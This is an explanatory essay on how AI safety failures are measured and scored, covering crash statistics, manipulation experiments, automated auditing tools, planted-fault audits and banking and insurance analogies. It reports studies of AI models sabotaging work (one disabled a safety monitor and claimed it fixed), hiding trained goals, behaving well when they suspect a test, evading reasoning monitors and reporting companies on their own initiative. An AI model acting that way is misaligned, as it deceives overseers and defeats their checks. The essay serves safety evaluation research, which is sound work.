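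The result for serious injuries is strong, even though the count of 3 is small. If the fleet was lucky and the expected number of such crashes was nearly 9, the top of the 95% range, that would still be about 85% below the human benchmark. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

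A single city may not provide enough miles to judge rare outcomes such as serious crashes. Waymo's data show 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta than human drivers would have had over the same 8.6 million miles, but the expected human total was only about 1.9. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. More common crashes can be assessed after fewer miles. Waymo (2026) had already found a statistically significant drop in Atlanta's injury and airbag crashes after 5.4 million miles.

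Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. Waymo's main comparison counts them together with serious injuries. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as the average US driver, we would expect about 3 or 4 deaths over 271 million miles, with an 11% to 20% chance of seeing one or none. The national rate is a rough guide because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways. Fewer serious crashes are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but this is an inference from a related outcome.

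Even here, the rates have to be compared with care. In 2022 US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its count with the human figure for crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is. People also fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human benchmark upwards for injuries, but not for serious injuries or crashes that set off airbags.

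### What does it cost to wait?

Over the 275 million miles that RAND's test requires, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would kill about three people on average. Society might accept this, since human drivers would kill about as many over the same distance. But if one failure could kill thousands, the first failure recorded would be the disaster that the testing was supposed to help prevent.

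A gradual release limits the damage from failures that people can notice and reverse. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion conversations a day and a new version fails once in 10 million. If the company gives the new version 1% of the conversations for one day, it should expect about one failure instead of 100. One failure does little harm if it is an insulting reply, but it could kill many people if it is a working recipe for a pandemic virus. There is also a 37% chance that the new version doesn't fail at all that day, and the company then goes ahead with the full release.

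The record also loses some of its value whenever the system changes. Many versions of Waymo's software drove those miles, so they are better evidence about the fleet's past safety than about the current version's. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one never did.

Waiting for failures to be reported doesn't help with failures that nobody notices. A serious car crash leaves an injured person and a police report, and the company has a legal duty to report it. But one of the intrusions by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months. Dangerous answers from the pharmacy's chatbot would be even harder to notice, because someone who falls ill after mixing two drugs may never connect the illness with a chatbot's reply. If the bot gives 5 dangerous answers a month and one in a hundred leads to a complaint, the chain will receive one complaint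 every 20 months on average.

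## How can failures without a reliable measure be tested?

People can easily agree on whether a car has crashed, but it is much harder to agree on whether a chatbot manipulated somebody or whether a model would sabotage its developer's work if it got the chance. Running more prompts won't settle either of these questions. Evaluators have found four partial solutions. They measure a model's effects on volunteers, use other models to search for bad behaviour, plant a fault to see whether their own auditors notice it, or act as if the danger is real until someone shows that it isn't.

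### Manipulation experiments on people

Google DeepMind tested how well Gemini 3 Pro could change the minds and choices of 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead offers evidence that the person is free to weigh and reject.

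Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. Some rated a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which argued for one side without revealing its instructions. Half of this group got a version with instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and the other half got a version with the same hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or make things up.

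Afterwards, everyone gave their view again and could act on it by using part of a small bonus to support a campaign group, invest in their chosen funds, or get a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

The percentages below come from the published counts. The first three rows cover only people who began on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

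| Outcome | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on an investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave money to a policy campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Participants' beliefs changed more than their behaviour, which an experiment that measured only beliefs would have missed. In the policy study, about 15 more in every 100 opponents changed sides after talking to the model than after reading cards, but only about 3 more in every 100 participants overall gave money, a difference that could be due to chance. The investment study was the only one in which the model clearly got more people to commit money.

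Much of the effect may be ordinary persuasion rather than manipulation, or may come from the difference between a conversation and a set of cards. In the policy chats, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Despite using these tactics more than three times as often, the model changed hardly any more minds, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changed minds. Akbulut and colleagues also review large experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that models persuade people mainly by including many facts.

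The supplement study is an exception, since instructing the model to manipulate participants raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. But participants found the model less helpful and more repetitive without those instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

Counting the manipulative tactics themselves would measure manipulation more directly, but the judge isn't accurate enough. It was right on about 95% of clear-cut examples and only 57% of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult replies, experts' agreement with the judge scored 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the experts' agreement with ordinary raters was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues can therefore measure something broader than manipulation fairly reliably, but their measure of manipulation itself is unreliable.

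Neither measures harm to society. The effects could be smaller outside the experiment, because the researchers asked for people's views straight after the chat and nobody argued the other side. They could also be larger, because each person had only one short text conversation about a subject with little at stake, whereas some people confide in a chatbot for months. The study didn't cover manipulation of whole groups, or models writing propaganda for others to spread. A bigger experiment wouldn't solve this, because it would be unethical to do people serious harm in order to measure it.

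The results also generalize poorly, so a developer who tests one subject in one country learns little about other subjects or countries. Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the investment results would have poorly predicted the supplement results.

Experiments on people are more reliable when they compare persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues cite work in which models persuaded people better than political consultants and human persuaders with a financial incentive to succeed. A company could use that comparison to define the measurable tier for manipulation that the EU's Code requires, though the tier would measure persuasive skill rather than harm.

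### Models that search for bad behaviour

These experiments require researchers to specify a failure in advance, but Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is for researchers who have only a rough idea of what might go wrong. A researcher describes a situation in a few lines, and an auditor model acts it out with the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents tools and their results, and goes back to try another approach when one reveals nothing. A judge model then scores each transcript for deception, sycophancy and other qualities, and people read the most worrying ones.

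In a first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models in 111 situations. In some, the model worked at a fictional company that was doing something wrong. Models with wide powers sometimes tried to report the company on their own initiative, even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspects that the models were following a familiar kind of story more than weighing the harm. A fixed set of harmful requests wouldn't have revealed this behavior.

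Findings like that one don't depend much on the judge, because anybody can read the transcript and see what the model did. The average scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which adds 70 new situations, explains that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since their size depends on how many of the situations invite the behaviour.

Bloom is a companion tool for measuring how often a behaviour occurs, given a description of it. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) have one model interpret the description and invent situations that might bring out the behaviour. An auditor acts out these situations, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Scores of 7 or more count as failures. The team tested 16 models for four behaviours, including resistance to shutdown and encouragement of users' delusions,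 after only a few days of design work.

To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their ranking with those of various models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order. This is good agreement, but with so few transcripts the true correlation could be between roughly 0.74 and 0.93. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts each, so the judge could be poor at one behaviour without anyone noticing.

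A rank correlation also cannot detect a judge that is consistently too lenient, which matters when a score of 7 is the threshold for failure. Gupta and colleagues checked this separately and found that people and the judge agreed best at the top and bottom of the scale. They had also refined the judge's instructions using mistakes made by the Claude models, which probably helped those models do well in the comparison.

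If a search doesn't find a behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the behaviour never occurs. When a behaviour doesn't appear in any of 111 situations, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 2.7% on its rate, but this bound applies only to situations like those tested, which are limited to the ones someone thought of.

Test results also depend on the auditor. Gupta and colleagues instructed one model to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. With most auditors, it scored about six points higher for this habit than an ordinary model did, but with GPT-5 as the auditor, it scored about one point higher. Anyone who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the model barely had the habit.

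### Planted faults

To judge how much it means when a search finds no faults, evaluators need to know how often the search misses them. They can find out by training a model to have a particular fault and giving it to auditors who don't know what the fault is. The result measures how well the auditors and their tools find the fault, not whether any model that people use has one.

In July 2025, Anthropic tried this with AI agents as the auditors. One agent had to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to keep secret. It could chat with the model, search the training data and use tools that read the model's internal activity. It succeeded 13% of the time and tended to stick with an early guess. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts would succeed about as often if someone could always recognise the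 right answer, so either the copies tended to miss the same things or the pooling lost some correct answers. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, disabled the monitor's detection and reported the problem fixed. After an automated auditor had produced about 2,100 transcripts, a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly; tossing a coin for each model would achieve this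 about one time in 32.

The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three harmful models. The auditor had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, including some in which the model said it intended to do harm. But the harmless models also behaved erratically at times, and the incriminating transcripts barely affected an average over thousands. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

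These saboteurs had not been trained to hide. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the task harder by training 56 models not to confess. They chose 14 faults, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and planted each one in four ways. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at the planted fault. The agent's guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary chat alone. The best extra tool, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

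The faults the agent found also depended on how it searched. When it could read Petri transcripts, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it caught models that gave in to users too easily in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and caught a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. Auditors may therefore find more faults by combining two mediocre methods than by using only the better one.

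Auditors can use results like these to estimate how much a clean audit lowers the chance that a new model has a hidden fault. Suppose that chance is 20% before the audit, and the audit finds 58% of such faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a fault is still about 10%.

That figure holds only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and even planted faults vary widely in how easy they are to find. With the best tool, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found about 85% of the faults that models had learned from documents describing them. Its overall rate implies that it found about 31% of the faults learned from examples of the behaviour. With a 31% detection rate, the chance that a model has a fault after a clean audit would be about 15%.

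Natural faults may be even harder to find. Researchers described each planted fault in a sentence or two and trained the model on thousands of texts about it, so auditors have a clear answer to look for. Anthropic's audits missed how severe the recklessness behind its cybersecurity incidents was, because it appeared mainly in unusual situations. On the other hand, the AuditBench models were trained to hide their faults, and a model with a natural fault may not be. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, for example. A fairer test would rerun an old audit on a model whose natural faults have since been discovered, using auditors who haven't heard about them.

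### Models that recognise the test

One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs shows how a test can mislead. In a simulated exchange, an employee demanded that the saboteur release another model outside the company without permission. The saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to harm Anthropic. It then considered whether the request was a test, since refusing might earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later. It refused, so an auditor who saw only the reply would have recorded good behaviour.

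In late 2025, Gupta and colleagues found that 4 of their 16 models regularly remarked that they might be in a test. The problem has persisted as models have improved. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together, these changes make auditing harder, because auditors can often tell that a model has recognised a test only from its written reasoning.

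To make its simulations more convincing, Anthropic rewrote the situations for the second version of Petri and added a filter that makes the auditor redo anything implausible. On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate of spoken suspicion by a median of 47%, but nobody knows how much they reduced unspoken suspicion.

Anthropic found that the changes also made the temptations so subtle that some models missed them. Models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative after the changes, but this may not mean that their behavior had improved. A later add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and software that surround a model in real use, and Anthropic considers these tests far more realistic. Some clues that the model is being tested will always remain, because a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority.

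Open-ended searches are probably affected most when a model suspects it is being tested, since they are meant to find out what it does when it thinks nobody is checking. The manipulation experiments are less affected because Gemini was told to persuade people, so the share of people it persuaded should be fairly reliable unless it held back on purpose. The 8.8% of replies with manipulative tactics it wasn't told to use is a less reliable figure, because a model that suspected a study might have behaved better than usual. Studies of planted faults may overestimate the auditors' ability, since Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to recognize tests and behave well in them.

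### Acting as if the danger is there

When no test can determine whether a model is dangerous, a company can still decide which mistake it would rather risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to rule out the need for these safeguards in earlier models. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

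OpenAI describes the same practice in the framework it published for regulators in 2026. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of capability tests as a minimum for what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. This caution proved right with Astra, because OpenAI later concluded that the model did have Critical cyber capabilities.

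Whether such caution is worth it depends on what it costs. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm that the safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or in other words if

*p* > *C* / *H*

If a harm would be 10,000 times as bad as the drawbacks of a safeguard against it, a probability of harm above 1 in 10,000 is enough to justify the safeguard. Extra safeguards on weapons questions meet this condition fairly easily, because few people ask such questions and the possible harm is enormous. These safeguards mainly hinder scientists who have good reasons to ask.

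The pharmacy's decision is less clear-cut. If the chain can't rule out dangerous mistakes and blocks all 10,000 monthly questions about drug combinations, it prevents about 5 dangerous answers and withholds 9,995 good ones. Blocking the questions is justified only if one dangerous answer is at least as bad as about 2,000 missing ones. That may well be true when customers can ask a pharmacist at the counter instead. At two in the morning, when they can't, some will guess, so withholding good answers does more harm.

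Shifting the burden of proof also gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. A company that restricts a model only after proving it dangerous loses nothing by lacking a test, but one that restricts every model it can't show to be safe loses money on models that a better test might clear.

Some test result must be able to lift the restrictions, though, or they become permanent whatever the model is like. OpenAI treats a low score on some of its tests as evidence that a model is probably below the threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is above it. However, a model that recognises the test could do badly on purpose. The better models get at this, the fewer dangers a careful company can rule out, until it has to treat every capable model as dangerous.

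The rule also needs a threshold, which is why it has helped more with weapons and cyberattacks than with manipulation. OpenAI has published no tier for manipulation, so there is no threshold a model could be presumed to have crossed. A company that wanted to presume the worst about manipulation would first have to decide what it would do differently, such as reviewing more conversations about elections or not letting business customers secretly instruct its model to argue for one side.

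## Should rare or poorly measured failures count in the overall score?

A company can assume the worst about its model and add safeguards without deciding what the safety score should include. But many buyers see little except the score, so evaluators still have to decide how to handle a type of failure they can't measure reliably.

Evaluators have six options for a class of failures that is rare or poorly measured. They can drop it from the overall score, count it as passed, count it as failed, publish a range of scores, show it in a separate row marked "unknown", or make it a veto condition, which is a requirement that a good average can't offset.

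### Six ways to score two unmeasured classes

Suppose ten classes matter equally. A system passes 98% of the tests in eight of them, and nobody has a reliable test for the other two, drug advice and manipulation. The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer finds a good test for drug advice and the system passes it 90% of the time.

| Choice | Published result now | Result after the developer tests drug advice |
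|---|---|---|
| Drop | 98% | 97.1% |
| Count as passed | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| Count as failed | 78.4% | 87.4% |
| Range | 78.4% to 98.4% | 87.4% to 97.4% |
| Separate rows | 98% on eight classes, two unknown | 97.1% on nine classes, one unknown |
| Veto condition | No approval, whatever the average | Approval depends on whether 90% is good enough, and still on manipulation |

Dropping the two classes gives the same score as assuming that they would also pass 98% of the time. That is only 0.4 points below the score if both were assumed to pass every time. A buyer who sees 98% can't tell that anything is missing, and a regulator can't tell whether the developer tried to test the other classes. The developer would lose almost a point by testing drug advice and publishing a 90% pass rate, which gives it a reason not to test. AILuminate drops bias from its grade in this way, although MLCommons discloses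 the omission.

Evaluators can count an untested class as passed by accident, though few would do so openly. If software adds up recorded failures and treats a blank as zero, a class with no tests gets a perfect result. The buyer then has false information, the regulator has a record of tests that never took place, and the developer would lose a full point by testing the class.

Counting an untested class as failed puts the burden of proof on the developer. McGregor and colleagues do something similar in BenchRisk, their scoring system for benchmarks. They start by assuming that each of the 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users is certain to happen (a likelihood of 1). They lower that likelihood only for precautions the benchmark's makers have taken. For example, two precautions that each halve it reduce it to 0.25.

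This approach suits a regulator who wants evidence. But a buyer who sees 78.4% can't distinguish a system that always fails in two classes from one that nobody has tested in them. Even a poor test result raises the score, since a 10% pass rate in drug advice would add a point. A developer can therefore gain a lot from a cheap, easy test. BenchRisk has a similar weakness, because McGregor and colleagues plan to accept benchmark makers' statements about their own precautions without proof.

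A range requires no guess about how the system would perform in the two untested classes. The bottom is its overall score if it always fails in them, and the top is its score if it never does. Buyers can still use the range to compare products. Suppose a rival system has good tests for all ten classes and passes 95% in each. The first system is better overall only if it would pass more than 83% of the time on average in its two untested classes, and a buyer can ask whether that is likely. A regulator who requires 90% overall can do the same calculation and find that the system must average at least 58% in those classes. The developer can see that each new test would narrow the range by 10 points, but will presumably advertise the top of the range, 98.4%.

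The range gets much wider when the untested classes are severe. If drug advice and manipulation each have 100 times the weight of the other classes, as in the earlier example of severity weights, the range runs from 3.8% to 99.9%. A range that wide is nearly useless as a score, but it is accurate, because almost all of the weight is on untested classes.

With separate rows, the pharmacy chain can see at once that drug advice is missing, and a regulator knows which evidence to request. The gap doesn't lower the developer's score, so any pressure to fill it has to come from readers. As MLCommons explains, AILuminate gives a grade for each class it tests and an overall grade, but it has no row for bias. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) recommends grading companies' frameworks from A to F on each criterion. It allows a single overall score but warns that this "would lose important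 nuances".

### Veto conditions

A veto condition gives a buyer or regulator a clear answer even when most results are good. A developer can't make up for failing a condition on weapons by doing better on hate speech.

The EU's Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a company to judge each systemic risk it has identified, as well as the overall risk, and to proceed only if it finds all of them acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. This requirement suits poorly measured failures well. For example, a company might accept the risk of manipulation only as long as its business customers can't give the model hidden political instructions. If it later allows such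 instructions, the approval lapses.

A milder approach is to report the lowest result next to the average, as McGregor and colleagues do for the 26 benchmarks they scored. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, ranks third by its average of 51 out of 100 but joint 18th by its lowest score, a 4 for how well its results will hold up over time. The trial version of AILuminate instead used the lowest grade as the overall grade. Both methods reveal weak results but miss any class that has no result.

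Every veto condition could also block a safe system by mistake. If ten classes of failure each have a veto, and each veto independently blocks a safe system 5% of the time, about 40% of safe systems will be blocked by at least one. Evaluators should therefore reserve vetoes for classes in which a single failure could do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

A veto can cover failures that nobody can measure if it depends on whether a safeguard is in place, instead of whether the failure rate is below a threshold. For example, the pharmacy chain could require a pharmacist to approve every answer about combining drugs before the customer sees it. An inspector can check whether that happens without knowing how often the chatbot is wrong.

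Who sets the condition also matters. Under the Code, companies define their own criteria and apply them to their own models. Khlaaf and Myers West object to this kind of arrangement in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the technology industry. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions.

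Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with estimating the risk. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about one a year per 10,000 people, a risk similar to the everyday ones people normally accept. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that governments have not yet agreed on what level of risk to accept from AI.

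### Objections to putting them in the score

Several good arguments for leaving out poorly measured classes apply only to the overall score. One is that noise can hide real differences between systems. Suppose two systems differ by one point overall, and 8,000 prompts in eight well-measured classes are enough to show it. Now add two classes in which the judge is typically off by 15 points in either direction, independently for each class and system. Each class makes up a tenth of the score, so these errors typically shift the gap between the systems by about 3 points, and the worse system would score higher more than a third of the time.

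This is a strong reason to keep the two classes out of the average. But reporting manipulation in a separate row adds no noise to the other eight results, and a precise comparison on eight classes doesn't establish which system is safer across all ten. Readers also don't have to rely on a doubtful number alone if they have the material behind it. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so its staff can see what the judge was scoring.

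Guesses can also make a score look more reliable than it is. A score of 78.4% looks like a measurement, although a fifth of it is an assumption. The problem gets worse when experts supply the missing numbers, because they may disagree even about whether a benchmark takes a given precaution, which should be easier to judge than how often a chatbot manipulates people. When five members of the BenchRisk team separately checked one benchmark for 196 possible precautions, they all agreed on only 117.

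Dropping a class of failures from the overall score amounts to guessing that it would have matched the average, and readers are less likely to notice this guess than an explicit estimate. Evaluators can instead give the missing class a range from 0 to 100%, which requires no expert opinion, and label it "unknown" so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement. If they use a narrower range, they should explain how they chose its limits.

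Adding new classes can also make scores harder to compare over time. If evaluators find reliable tests for drug advice and manipulation next year, and the system passes 70% of the tests in each, its overall score falls from 98% to 92.4% even though the system hasn't changed. Buyers might conclude that it has become less safe, and the developer might regret helping to build the tests. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the old eight-class score alongside the new ten-class score for a few years. Statistical offices face a similar problem when they change the goods in a price index.

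### Objections to testing them at all

Some objections go further and cast doubt on whether evaluators should test for this class of failures at all. Weak proxies, for example, are easy to game. If a disclaimer is enough to pass a test of drug advice, a developer can train its chatbot to add one to every answer, and the score will improve while the answers remain just as dangerous. Yu and colleagues warn that relying on fixed metrics encourages both this kind of gaming and "target fixation", in which people focus on the metric and overlook the harm.

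Developers are more tempted to game a score when more depends on it, so a weak proxy does more damage in a headline score that affects sales than in a private test that developers use to find problems. Keeping the judge secret also makes gaming harder. McGregor and colleagues note that a developer with a copy of AILuminate's judge could filter out every reply it would flag and get a perfect score, which is one reason MLCommons doesn't release it.

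Excluding these failures also invites gaming. A developer that expects to do badly in some class of failure can call it unmeasurable and leave it out. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide whether a test is good enough, and the class should keep its row in the meantime.

Counting untested classes as failed could also misdirect a safety team's limited staff. In the example, perfecting all eight measured classes would add just 1.6 points to the score, while new tests for the other two could add up to 20. A developer might move people from suicide prevention, where they know how to make progress, to manipulation tests that may never work. More users could then come to harm even though the score went up.

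Khlaaf and Myers West raise a political version of this worry, arguing that companies use talk of an arms race and speculative "existential" risks to justify weaker safety standards for systems that could harm soldiers and civilians now. They want AI systems in military and other critical uses to meet the standards that already apply to such technology, but they don't propose a shorter list of dangers. Their paper therefore supports scepticism about speculative dangers more than it supports leaving classes of failure out of the score.

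A first attempt at a test often takes little work. The recklessness behind Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents looked very rare in the company's old records, but the model failed in most runs once somebody built the right exercise. Yu and colleagues call it essential to look for undiscovered failures because they do real harm, though they accept that no one can list them all. If a serious attempt produces no usable test, the team can reasonably go back to work that it knows will help people.

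The hardest objection concerns tiny probabilities of enormous harm. Suppose the eight measured classes together cause an expected 200 deaths a year, and someone adds a class in which an AI system kills all 8 billion people, with a probability of one in a million per year. That class adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, or 98% of the new total. At one in a billion, it adds 8, or about 4%. No existing test could determine which probability is closer to the truth, so the total would depend mostly on the evaluator's guess.

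That is a decisive argument against including such guesses in a single sum of expected harm. It is a much weaker argument against testing, because evaluators can test for many of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. For example, they can test whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous virus, and attach a veto condition to the result, without estimating the probability that anyone will release the virus.

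Evaluators still need a way to exclude far-fetched dangers, since anyone can invent a disaster with unlimited stakes. It is sensible to require a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, which is already one of OpenAI's five criteria. This is a better filter than OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, which can exclude a danger merely because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

It therefore seems best to score only the well-measured classes, report that score with its coverage and a row for each unknown class, and add veto conditions for the few classes where one failure could be catastrophic. This doesn't settle how strict a requirement should be when there is hardly any data, but banks and insurers already have rules for that.

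### How banks treat risks without enough data

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* is part of an international standard that countries adopt through their own laws. It covers banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Capital is the bank's own money, which can absorb losses before depositors or other lenders lose money.

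A bank divides its possible losses among risk factors, such as an interest rate or the share price of a small company. For factors with enough price data, it calculates the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes during a period of stress. For factors without enough data, it follows a different procedure:

1. The bank writes a stress scenario that is at least as cautious as the calculation for well-measured factors. It must assume that it would take at least 20 days to get out of the position, compared with 10 days for the most easily traded assets.
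2. The loss in that scenario becomes the charge for the factor.
3. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss.
4. The bank combines these charges and adds the result to the capital it holds against the well-measured factors.

For most factors, the formula for combining the charges is

combined charge = √[(0.6 × sum of the losses)² + 0.64 × sum of the squared losses]

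Suppose a bank paid $10 million for each of two assets, and each depends on one factor that has too little data. If the supervisor accepts scenarios in which both assets lose 30% of their value, each loss is $3 million and the combined charge is about $4.9 million. If the supervisor rejects both scenarios, each loss is $10 million and the combined charge is about $16.5 million. The charge is less than $20 million because the formula allows for the chance that the two worst losses won't happen at once.

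This gives banks a strong reason to collect data or write a convincing scenario. Good results elsewhere also can't reduce the charge, because banks add it to the rest of their capital requirement instead of averaging it in.

However, the rule applies only to listed factors. The standard sets a minimum list, but banks design their own models and may leave out other factors unless the supervisor decides that they need capital. A risk that neither the bank nor the supervisor has noticed gets no capital charge, just as a failure class that nobody has thought of is missing from a safety report.

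Two rules in the same standard are useful for rare failures. When banks model the risk that a borrower defaults, they must assume a probability of at least 0.03% a year, even if the borrower has never missed a payment. They must also estimate losses that should occur in only one year out of 1,000. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision accepts that no bank can check such an estimate directly against its records, so it requires indirect checks such as stress tests. These tests must go beyond past events.

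### What would an AI version look like?

AI evaluators could copy the principle that missing data leads to a stricter requirement instead of an exemption. They could also make the developer responsible for writing the scenario. The size of the charge is much harder to copy.

Banks can add up losses because they are all in money, but there is no agreed way to weigh a defamatory answer, a leaked medical record and a death against each other. Starr noticed a related difficulty even within one kind of harm. As Khlaaf and Myers West explain, many people consider it worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, although the total number of days is the same. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by setting a separate requirement for each class of harm instead of combining them.

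Assuming the maximum possible loss doesn't work well for AI either. A bank that buys bonds for $10 million can't lose more than $10 million on them, but the harm from a model that helps someone make a pandemic virus has no such limit. If evaluators always assumed the maximum, they could never approve a capable model. Some of a bank's bets can also lose an unlimited amount in theory, and for those the EU's rules require the bank to use expert judgement to estimate a loss that it is 99.95% certain not to exceed. Experts can base that estimate on long records of market prices, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

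Capital also pays for losses after they happen, but no reserve can bring back people who have died. The closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that limits the harm in advance. A developer with no accepted test for manipulation could write a severe scenario, such as a business customer secretly instructing the model to favour one political candidate across a million conversations, and show which safeguards would stop this or catch it early. If a supervisor found the scenario too mild, the developer would have to apply the strictest available safeguard, perhaps a complete ban on hidden instructions about politics.

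That arrangement needs a supervisor with the power to reject scenarios. In EU banking law, *Article 325bk Calculation of stress scenario risk measure* (2019) requires banks to develop extreme scenarios "to the satisfaction of their competent authorities" for all risk factors that lack enough data. The Code of Practice doesn't make AI companies wait for the AI Office to approve their scenarios before they release a model, so a company that writes a mild scenario faces no automatic penalty.

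### How insurers allow for events not in their data

Insurers have to estimate what they will pay out in future, but their records don't contain every kind of claim that could arise. The EU's insurance law, Solvency II, defines the best estimate as the "probability-weighted average of future cash-flows". Because this average covers all possible outcomes, it has to include those that have never happened, although the law doesn't mention a separate allowance for them. This was a change for many insurers, which had previously allowed only for what they could reasonably foresee.

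The UK kept a version of these rules after leaving the EU. Its insurance supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), prefers the term "events not in data" to "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the records without being rare. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was one such failure, common in use but absent from OpenAI's release tests.

Insurers have no agreed method for the calculation. *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers* (2015), by a working party of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, describes several, including three that the Lloyd's insurance market had suggested:

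- Use history. If unforeseen kinds of claim, such as those for asbestos, turned up three times in 30 years and each added 20% to the insurer's costs, the allowance is 2% a year.
- Write scenarios. The insurer lists possible events, gives each a probability and a cost, and adds up the products. The weakness is that realistic probabilities are almost impossible to assign.
- Extend the curve. The insurer fits a statistical curve to its past claims, assumes that the records are missing the worst part of it, such as the top 0.5%, and works out how much that part would raise the average.

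Lloyd's favoured the third method, but its result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If claims follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the missing 0.5% raises the average by about 6% when the standard deviation on that scale is 1, and by about 39% when it is 2. The working party notes that insurers usually have very little evidence about what share of claims is missing. An AI evaluator would have even less, because nobody has decades of data on harm from chatbots.

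The allowances are also hard to compare between insurers. One insurer may include a pending court case in its ordinary estimate while another treats it as an event not in the data, so the second needs a larger allowance for the same risk. The allowance can even be negative, for example if a new way of handling claims is likely to save money. The working party still thinks it is useful to bring people from different departments together to imagine what could go wrong, whether or not the insurer uses their numbers.

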